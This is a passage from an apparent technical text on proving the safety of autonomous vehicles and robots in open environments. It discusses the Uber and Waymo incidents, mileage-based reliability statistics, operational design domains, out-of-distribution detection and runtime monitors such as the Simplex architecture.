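Hodge and colleagues tried to make the search for unusual scenarios more effective. Engineers cannot write enough of them by hand, and random generation finds them only by luck. Other tools they review start from crash reports or logs of earlier failures, which must already exist. Their own method uses two language models that run on a laptop. One proposes scenarios from descriptions of the environment, the system and its requirements, and the other criticises them so that the first can revise them.

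The test used a simulated robot in a circular room. The robot had to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order while steering around obstacles, with a laser sensor that covered only the area ahead. It had trained for this over 15 million runs with random layouts. The program then ran each new layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded 45 times or fewer, collided more than 24 times or reached less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the language model had to produce similar layouts. Otherwise, the model had to produce different ones.

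The comparison covered 512 layouts from the language models and 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about four in five runs on the random layouts. On the language models' layouts, it completed fewer runs and collided more often. In one layout, with obstacles packed closely around the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 runs. The researchers matched such results with the written descriptions of the layouts and identified two triggering conditions: a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, and a blocked tile that forced the robot, which had no rear sensor, to reverse.

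This result is useful, but it does not show that the language models arrange a room better than chance. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for each, whereas the random generators spread their choices over the whole range. More obstacles make any room harder, so a fairer test would compare the models with random layouts of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. The models also sometimes exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, and some of their revisions made a difficult layout easy again. Hodge and colleagues recommend using their method alongside random generation, which covered the room more evenly.

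Hodge and colleagues describe each failure their search finds as a move from area 3 to area 2. This is true if "unknown" means that nobody had tested the layout before. But every layout consists of the same static obstacles and tiles, since the file format allows nothing else. The search can therefore find only new arrangements of things the engineers have already described, and it could never have produced the lorry with the traffic lights. They plan to add moving obstacles, and they acknowledge that no absolute measure exists of how much of the unknown area a search has covered.

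### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at more than 40 miles per hour, so she was about 100 metres away, more than enough distance to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it didn't recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't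 designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The main gap was in the specification, because the designers had not planned for someone on foot at that spot. The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time, although the system classified her poorly. Testing should have revealed the gap, and in a sense the fatal drive was such a test. Its safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators.

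The open environment does little to excuse this omission. People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, and any list of a few dozen road situations would have included that. The case shows that a specification can be incomplete simply because its writers left something out.

### The stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Under Texas law, drivers who approach it must stop and remain stopped. Waymo's cars usually stopped. They also had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, which included school buses.

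Both rules are sensible, and they had coexisted without causing this problem. Then, in a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way. They drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

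The first known case occurred on 22 September, soon after Waymo widely distributed the release. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while examining an increase in such events. The company installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. It knew of twelve traffic citations and no collisions. By then, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had written to Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. The district wanted the cars off the road during student pick-up and drop-off.

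According to Waymo, the specification had a gap because the rule about staying stopped did not clearly take precedence over the rule about keeping out of the way. The cars in these cases had perceived the bus and begun to stop for it, but they misjudged what it was about to do. Testing also had a gap, since the changed prediction software reached public roads before anyone noticed its effect on a rule that had worked until then. A test in which the bus stands still for a minute might have revealed this effect, provided the tester checked that the car both stopped and stayed stopped.

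Incidents continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers as far as the account indicates, also passed the bus during that stop.

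This time the car's software was uncertain about what it saw, and the person who checked wrongly told it that a rule about school buses didn't apply. The car's actions therefore didn't contradict the rule. Burton and McDermid would probably call this a systemic failure, their term for a failure that arises from interactions between a system's components or between the system and its environment, including the people and organisations around it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

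On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo said all cars had the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the number of citations also depends on how often someone records a violation.

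The case illustrates assurance uncertainty. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the correction before installing it. That may well be true of the conflict between the two rules, but the public needed assurance that the cars would stay stopped for school buses whatever the reason they might otherwise move. Validating the fix for the rule conflict is little evidence that the cars would stay stopped after a mistaken answer from Michigan.

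### How SACE builds an argument anyway

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York have developed an eight-stage method for arguing that a system is safe in an environment that nobody can describe completely. Their *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* uses "autonomous" for any system that can take decisions without direct human control, so the method also applies to heteronomous systems such as the airport shuttle.

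The top claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, splits into one claim about operation inside a defined operating context and another about operation outside it. The context consists of what the system is meant to do by itself, a model of its operating domain (a generalised ODD), and a set of operating scenarios. McDermid and colleagues start with the context because a humanoid robot may be physically the same in a factory and a retirement home, but the hazards are different.

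For the shuttle, analysts would use the first stage to describe the service road, the people on it, and scenarios such as passing a parked baggage truck. In the second, they would look for hazardous scenarios by examining the shuttle's decisions and its interactions with everything around it. For example, a passenger might step out from behind the truck while the shuttle is passing it.

The third stage defines a safe operating concept, which specifies how the shuttle must operate to keep the hazards under control. It might limit the speed to 10 kilometres per hour next to any stationary vehicle. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier example, the shuttle would then stop in about 2.7 metres. The fourth stage turns this concept into requirements for the system, including one to detect a person at that distance or farther. These requirements are as testable as those for the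 press. The later stages cover the design, failures such as the software classifying a person as a suitcase, departures from the operating context, and verification.

So far, the process resembles the classical sequence with more documentation. The main addition is a set of separate arguments about whether the earlier steps are adequate. The maker must give evidence that the operating context is suitable, that the set of hazardous scenarios is sufficient, and that the safe operating concept controls them. For the press, engineers could mostly take the equivalent points for granted. The claim about operation outside the context also matters because it requires the maker to plan for cases where the description is wrong or the shuttle leaves the conditions it was designed for.

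This method doesn't remove the semantic gap. The first-stage pattern that McDermid and colleagues reproduce includes the claim that the relevant operating scenarios are "completely and correctly identified". Nobody can literally prove this in an open environment. An assessor can only ask how the maker searched for scenarios, who reviewed the result, and how often new scenarios still turned up towards the end of the search. The method does make this weak point visible, which helps because an assessor can challenge a written claim more easily than an unwritten assumption.

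Hawkins and colleagues also assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, though they explain why one is difficult to find. People may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a human doing the same job, new risks have to be weighed against benefits, and legal and ethical considerations also matter. A maker who turns to SACE because ISO 21448 provides no number won't find one there either. The method also relies on an existing safety process that traces requirements from the whole system down to its components and checks them at each level, so it can't substitute for that process.

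SACE also covers only the work before a system goes into service. Waymo discovered its school bus problem through field monitoring, after a software change had altered how two old rules worked together. A maker using SACE could respond to such a problem by revising the operating scenarios and the safe operating concept, but would need a separate process to detect it. Nolte and colleagues consider such monitoring necessary because the environment is open. They add that a company with a good safety culture must, in severe cases, be able to ground its whole fleet until it has fixed the problem.

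## How much testing an open environment demands

A manufacturer that can't specify every hazard in advance might instead try to prove a car safe by test-driving it and counting the accidents. The count would include accidents caused by hazards nobody had anticipated, such as a mattress on a motorway. Basic statistics gives the distance the car would have to drive, which is enormous when accidents are rare.

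### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car drives n miles, and in each mile it has the same probability p of a failure, such as a fatal crash, regardless of what happened in the other miles. The probability that it drives all n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np).

If this probability is very small and the car still gets through without a failure, that is evidence that its true failure rate is lower than p. To exclude p with a confidence of 1 − α, the probability must be no more than α, which gives

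n ≥ −ln(α) / p.

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to drive about 3,000 miles without a failure to exclude a rate of one failure in 1,000 miles. "95% confidence" means that a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 5% of the time. The probability that the car is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

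*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this bound to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Dividing 3 by this rate gives a test of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

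Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive to measure their failure rate precisely, or to show that they are better than human drivers. All the distances in the table are for 95% confidence.

| What the test should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
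| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are better than human drivers, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even at the distance in the last row, a test has a 20% chance of missing the improvement. Tests based on injury rates require about a seventieth of the distance of those based on death rates, because injuries are about 70 times as frequent.

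Aircraft software has to meet far lower failure rates. If a flight control program may fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours, the bound requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software because they require exorbitant amounts of testing. Models that extrapolate from the failures found so far don't avoid the problem.

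One proposed way to reduce the testing needed is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that an accident happens only if all versions fail together. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli call independence the key assumption of the approach. Testing that assumption directly would mean looking for joint failures as rare as the failures in the original test.

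*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while another part states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What an open world adds

The bound assumes that the test miles are a fair sample of the miles to come. A warehouse operator can keep conditions much the same, but nobody can do this for a city. The bound also assumes that the miles are independent. A car that misjudges one flooded lane may well misjudge the next three on the same evening, so its failures can come in clusters, with long failure-free periods between them. Such a period is weaker evidence than the same number of independent failure-free miles. Salako and Zhao (2022) model this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* with a second probability,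 that the next run fails if the last one did.

Engineers usually fix the cause of a failure and then resume testing. How much this reduces the risk depends on how many types of hazard contribute to it. Suppose two cars each have one dangerous failure per million hours, but the first car's risk comes from ten types of hazard, each with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the second's comes from 100,000 types, each with a rate of 10⁻¹¹. The cars are equally likely to pass a failure-free test, but removing one type of hazard cuts the first car's risk by 10% and the second's by 0.001%.

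A hazard with rate λ causes at least one failure within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which reaches one half when t = ln(2)/λ. If engineers remove every hazard as soon as it causes a failure, they can expect to halve the first car's risk in about 7 million hours. They need 69 billion hours to do the same for the second car, and by then they will have dealt with some 50,000 different failures.

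A distribution like the second car's has a "heavy tail", because very rare events together make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could defeat a "simplistic drive/fail/fix" approach, and suggests generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. For example, a car that stops for any large object in its lane needs no separate fix for mattresses. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights should count as an unusual case for a robotaxi. He considers remote assistance the "unlikely hero" in such cases, provided that companies take its effectiveness seriously. That condition matters because remote assistants can make mistakes, as the assistant in Michigan did when wrongly telling a Waymo car that no school bus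 was signalling.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A log of unusual situations can give some idea of how many kinds are still missing from it. Suppose engineers have logged N situations and sorted them into types, and n₁ of these types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next situation is of a new type at

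n₁ / N.

To derive it, let pᵢ be the probability that a situation is of type i. The Nth situation is new if it is of some type that didn't occur in the previous N − 1, which has a probability of

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

The expected number of types that occur exactly once among all N situations is

Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1),

because the single occurrence can be in any of the N places. This is N times the first sum, so n₁/N estimates the probability that the Nth situation was new. If N is large, the probability for the next one is almost the same.

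For example, a fleet's log might contain 2,000 unusual situations, including 60 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual situation is a new type is then 60/2,000, or 3%. If the fleet logs 100 unusual situations a day, the engineers should expect about three new types a day. If 400 types have occurred only once after 20,000 entries, the estimate is still 2% with a log ten times as long, which suggests a heavy tail.

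The estimate concerns how often new types occur, regardless of how dangerous they are, so it can't separate what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios from unknown harmless ones. It also depends on how the engineers define a type. If they log suitcases and mattresses together as "object on the road", fewer types will occur only once, and the estimate will fall even though the road hasn't changed. Situations that neither the car nor any person noticed won't be in the log.

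### New cities and new software

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives reasons to doubt conclusions drawn from mileage. Every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that their calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

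*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires that the test miles behind a reliability claim come from the same version of the software. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, one version would have to stay in use for 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles. With weekly updates, each version would drive only about 4 million. The maker therefore has to argue that miles driven by older versions still count.

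When engineers update conventional software, they can identify the parts they didn't change. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that this is harder with a trained model, because fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular task) changes the model's internal weights, which makes earlier validation obsolete. Waymo's school bus problem, which began with a software update, shows that miles driven before an update may give little warning of the problems it introduces.

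Moving to a new city also raises the question of whether earlier test miles still count, even if the software stays the same. However many miles a system has driven in a dry city, they will include few failures caused by snow.

### What evidence from before the road test can buy

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to give earlier evidence some weight. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify a full set of starting probabilities for a new car. When failures are rare, the result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities, so an arbitrary choice can make an unsafe car look safe.

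Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. The main inputs are a target failure rate ε and the assessor's confidence θ, before the road test, that the car meets this target. Many prior distributions fit these two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

If the test produces no failures, this distribution places a probability of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It places the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to exclude, because a car that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to catch. After n failure-free miles, the probability that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

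θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε to a target 100 times lower. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the target, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death. At 10% confidence, it must drive 476 million. At about 50%, the requirement matches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

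Like the simple bound, the method assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles. It also needs a good reason for the choice of θ, because being 90% sure before the road test that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the record of similar systems and on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This would work well for the light curtain on the press, but less well in an open environment, where the subsystem's specification may be incomplete.

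Failures during the test can greatly increase the mileage required. To establish a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. This result also depends on the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which nobody can measure on the road. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst on any car. With 10⁻¹² instead, their formula gives about 2.2 billion miles.

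Much less testing is needed where failures matter less, as they may for farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas. To show no more than one failure in 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets a target ten times stricter needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the simple bound.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how far evidence carries over to a new city or software version. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that it is no less safe in city B. To make the same claim for city B at 95% confidence, the car needs:

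- no further miles if the assessor is certain of this,
- about 19 million miles at 99% confidence,
- about 170 million miles at 80% confidence.

The last figure is more than city A required. For city A, the assessor was 90% confident that the car met a very strict target, but for city B the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is no worse there than in A. Very good results in A can even increase the distance required in B, because they make it more likely that A was the easier city.

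Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can make two kinds of error: intervening needlessly and failing to intervene when it should. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor who tries to use it conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even a detailed log may not show which errors occurred, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

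Zhao and colleagues also advise against judging safety by how often test drivers take over. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger and avoid harm only by luck, and they may become less alert as the car improves. Takeovers can fall over several years even if the latest update was not an improvement.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to introduce the cars in stages. The company would start with a small fleet to limit harm, then expand it as the cars accumulate safe driving.

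### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways. The table shows crashes per million miles.

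| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates correspond to about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 182 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had 1,023. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% intervals for the reductions are about 85% to 99% for the serious crashes and 79% to 85% for all injury crashes.

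The reduction varies considerably by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. Rear-end crashes were lower by only about half, at 88 against 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include crashes in which a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the difference (9 against 13) isn't statistically significant.

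Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures are the company's own, but they come from crash reports that NHTSA requires, and other researchers can download the data. The injury benchmark corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

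The mileage is therefore strong evidence that, in these cities and on these types of street, Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock doubted in 2016 that test driving could ever provide enough evidence about injuries, but Waymo's fleet has now driven farther than any distance their table gives for injuries.

### What the mileage leaves open

In the Center for Auto Safety's interview *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman said there wasn't enough data to know whether Waymo was saving lives. He put its total then at 25 or 30 million miles, about a third of the distance human drivers would be expected to cover before the first death. The fleet has since driven about nine times as far, and human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance at the 2013 national rate. That is almost exactly the point at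 which the failure-free bound begins to apply, but only if nobody has died and the cars and conditions have stayed the same. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads. Waymo itself considers the mileage too small for a significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately.

A new city also needs its own evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injury or death in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers have 0.22 such crashes per million miles, so cars no safer than human drivers would average about 1.9 over that distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is below the human rate would take about 13.6 million miles without such a crash. Reductions in crashes with any injury range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, which is some reason to expect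 a benefit in similar cities. But none of the five cities has appreciable snowfall, so these results are weak evidence about winter driving in Minneapolis.

Critics also question the comparison with the average human driver. Koopman (2023) notes that about 28% of fatal crashes involve alcohol and 26% involve speeding, and proposes comparing the cars with an unimpaired, attentive driver in a new car. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that a fair comparison must control for factors such as weather, traffic and drivers' age. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on present-day traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses the age of cars. It found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years, and 92% fewer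 than all human-driven cars. The benchmark still doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher at night.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results in the New York Times with a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes him as calling driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replies that the trend will be trustworthy only after billions of miles. That distance agrees with most of Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths, but it is far more than the statistics require for injuries. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because a drug keeps the same formula throughout a trial, while Waymo's figures combine many software releases. Waymo defends combining them as common practice in vehicle safety research and points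 out that splitting the miles by release would make the results less certain.

An average over all releases can also hide a particular fault. The school bus fault had caused no known collisions by the time of the recall, so it would not have appeared in the crash statistics. Waymo uses its own approval criteria and a safety case, rather than these statistics, to decide beforehand whether a new release is safe enough. It later checks the crash record to see whether the process worked.

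## Limiting the domain, monitoring the system and falling back safely

Engineers cannot use a specification or a mileage record to show that the airport shuttle is safe in every situation that might arise on its service road. They therefore make narrower claims that they have a better chance of proving. The table lists four common claims of this kind, each of which depends on assumptions that may be wrong in an open world.

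| Measure | Narrower claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the domain | The shuttle is safe in dry daylight and detects when these conditions end | The sensors recognise the limits, and nothing inside the limits confuses the shuttle |
| Add a runtime monitor | Whatever the driving software requests, a simpler component keeps the shuttle within set bounds | The bounds are right, and so are the monitor's measurements |
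| Hand over to a human | Somebody takes over when the shuttle cannot continue | That person is attentive, quick enough and aware of what is going on |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The shuttle can always bring itself to a stop | A stopped shuttle is safer than a moving one |

### Detecting the edge of the domain

An operational design domain (ODD) reduces what a vehicle's maker has to prove, but only if the vehicle reacts properly when it leaves the ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The maker has to show that the truck correctly measures the conditions and compares them with the permitted ones. It also has to show that leaving the ODD triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the truck to a minimal risk condition.

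Once the trucks are in service, the maker can check the argument against indicators such as the share of snowfalls that the trucks fail to detect and the share of fallback manoeuvres that fail. Suppose the trucks miss 2% of snowfalls and 1% of the manoeuvres fail. About 3% of the trucks that drive into snow then have no proper fallback, even if every comparison with the ODD is correct.

An undetected exit from the ODD may have no visible effect at first. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle outside its ODD that can still drive but can no longer perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a fault then occurs, whether the vehicle stops safely could depend on luck. Conditions that hover near a limit can also cause a vehicle to leave and re-enter its ODD repeatedly. This would happen, for example, if the ODD excluded data-link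 delays above 250 milliseconds and the delay fluctuated around that value. One remedy would be to readmit the vehicle only after the delay has stayed below 200 milliseconds for a minute.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research in which a vehicle detects that it is approaching a limit of its ODD and restricts its operation before reaching it. The shuttle, whose ODD ends at a wind speed of 12 metres per second, might slow down when the wind reaches 10. This gives it more time to stop, but somebody has to choose and test the extra threshold.

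### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Detecting when a car leaves its ODD does not help with the sheet of silver foil, which may blow across the road on a dry, bright day while the car is still inside its ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the real world, the ODD within it, and the part of the ODD that an AI model covers adequately. For a sign detector in European cars, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A European sign missing from the training data is inside it, but the model may still misread the sign.

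Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases. The detector scores how well each input fits the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and they report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts as the error rate. Rejecting even 5% of familiar inputs would be a problem for the shuttle. If it passes 1,000 familiar objects an hour and judges each one once, it will raise about 50 false alarms an hour.

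In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors wrongly accepted 655 photographs that had been mislabelled in a well-known collection. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which had been labelled as an electric ray. The photographs show things outside the collection's 1,000 classes, so a good detector should reject them. At the 95% threshold, every combination of image classifier and detector accepted at least 51% of them. These photographs are deliberately hard, since they had already misled people, and they have nothing to do with driving. For one classifier, the error rate was 3.8 times as high as on another recent test set, so an error rate means little unless the maker also states which unfamiliar images it used.

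Results on driving images look much better. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, score each detected object in a street scene by comparing it only with familiar objects of similar size in the image, because small and large objects tend to get different scores regardless of familiarity. Given a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar object, the method ranks them correctly about 95% or 97.5% of the time, depending on where the unfamiliar objects come from, whereas guessing would achieve 50%.

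This benchmark can overstate a detector's performance. Its familiar and unfamiliar objects come from different image collections, so a detector can score well by recognising the style of a collection instead of the object. The method also scores only objects that the car's software has already found, so it would not score the silver foil if the software took it for part of the road. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on the rate of false alarms, provided that new familiar objects are statistically like the reference ones. They offer no such limit for missed objects, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because that would require a representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

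Other recent work is less encouraging. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a test with 3.1 million industrial images, found that existing methods accept too many unfamiliar objects when they have to keep nearly all the familiar ones. For example, one method accepted 57.6% of the cigarette butts it should have rejected. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors on the grounds that a learned detector would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD.

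### What three monitors achieved on a runway

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three monitors for a test system that detects the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are inside the ODD. The second checks whether the image is unusually bright, colourful, complex or rich in edges compared with the training images. The third compares the neural network's internal signals with those it produced when its output was correct.

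The table gives their results for 2,212 simulated images, as percentages of all images except in the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Network signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
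| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected four in ten images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 40% of the errors. An aircraft would still get a wrong result from 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical systems.

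The comparison puts the ODD monitor at a slight disadvantage, because it is meant to reject every image from outside the ODD, even if the network is right. The appearance monitor was also useful on images that the researchers had blurred, brightened or otherwise degraded. It caught every error when the images were badly out of focus, but missed about 30% of errors when they had a heavy blur like that of frosted glass. With even slight random noise, it rejected almost every image, including the 68% on which the network was right. That may be acceptable if noise is rare and the pilot can land without the system, but not if the system is the only way to find the runway.

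### A simple component that overrules a complex one

Engineers can also leave the complex software unverified and verify a simple component that limits what that software can do. Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover it.

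Suppose the shuttle is heading for a parked baggage truck at a distance x, with speed v, and can brake at a rate b. It can still stop in time if

x ≥ v² / (2b).

When the shuttle brakes, both sides of this inequality shrink at the same rate, v, so if it holds when braking starts, it holds until the shuttle stops. The decision module only has to keep the shuttle in states where the inequality holds. At 8 metres per second and a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10.7 metres. Suppose the truck is 12 metres away and the software requests the same speed for another tenth of a second. The shuttle will then be 11.2 metres away, so the module allows it. If the software repeats the request, the module rejects it, because the shuttle would end up 10.4 metres away. The shuttle instead brakes and stops half a metre from the truck.

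The software that steers, plans and recognises objects may contain millions of parameters, but the module's rule fits on one line, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. Rueß and Burton state the same condition for automatic emergency braking. If S is the set of safe states and EB is the braking function, the maker has to prove that EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from a safe state always leaves the car in a safe state. The proof still relies on the measured distance x and the braking rate b, and the module has no x to check if the sensors do not detect the truck.

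ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two versions of this idea. In clause 10.2.2, a monitor watches the AI component's inputs, outputs or internal state, and switches to a back-up if it detects a problem. The back-up may be a conventional controller or turning off the power. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the monitor may itself use AI, but the maker then has to justify that it is sufficiently independent of the component it watches. In clause 10.2.3, a supervision function keeps the AI component within a "safe envelope" at all times. If the envelope is too tight, the component can only do what the supervision function would have done, so there is little point in having it.

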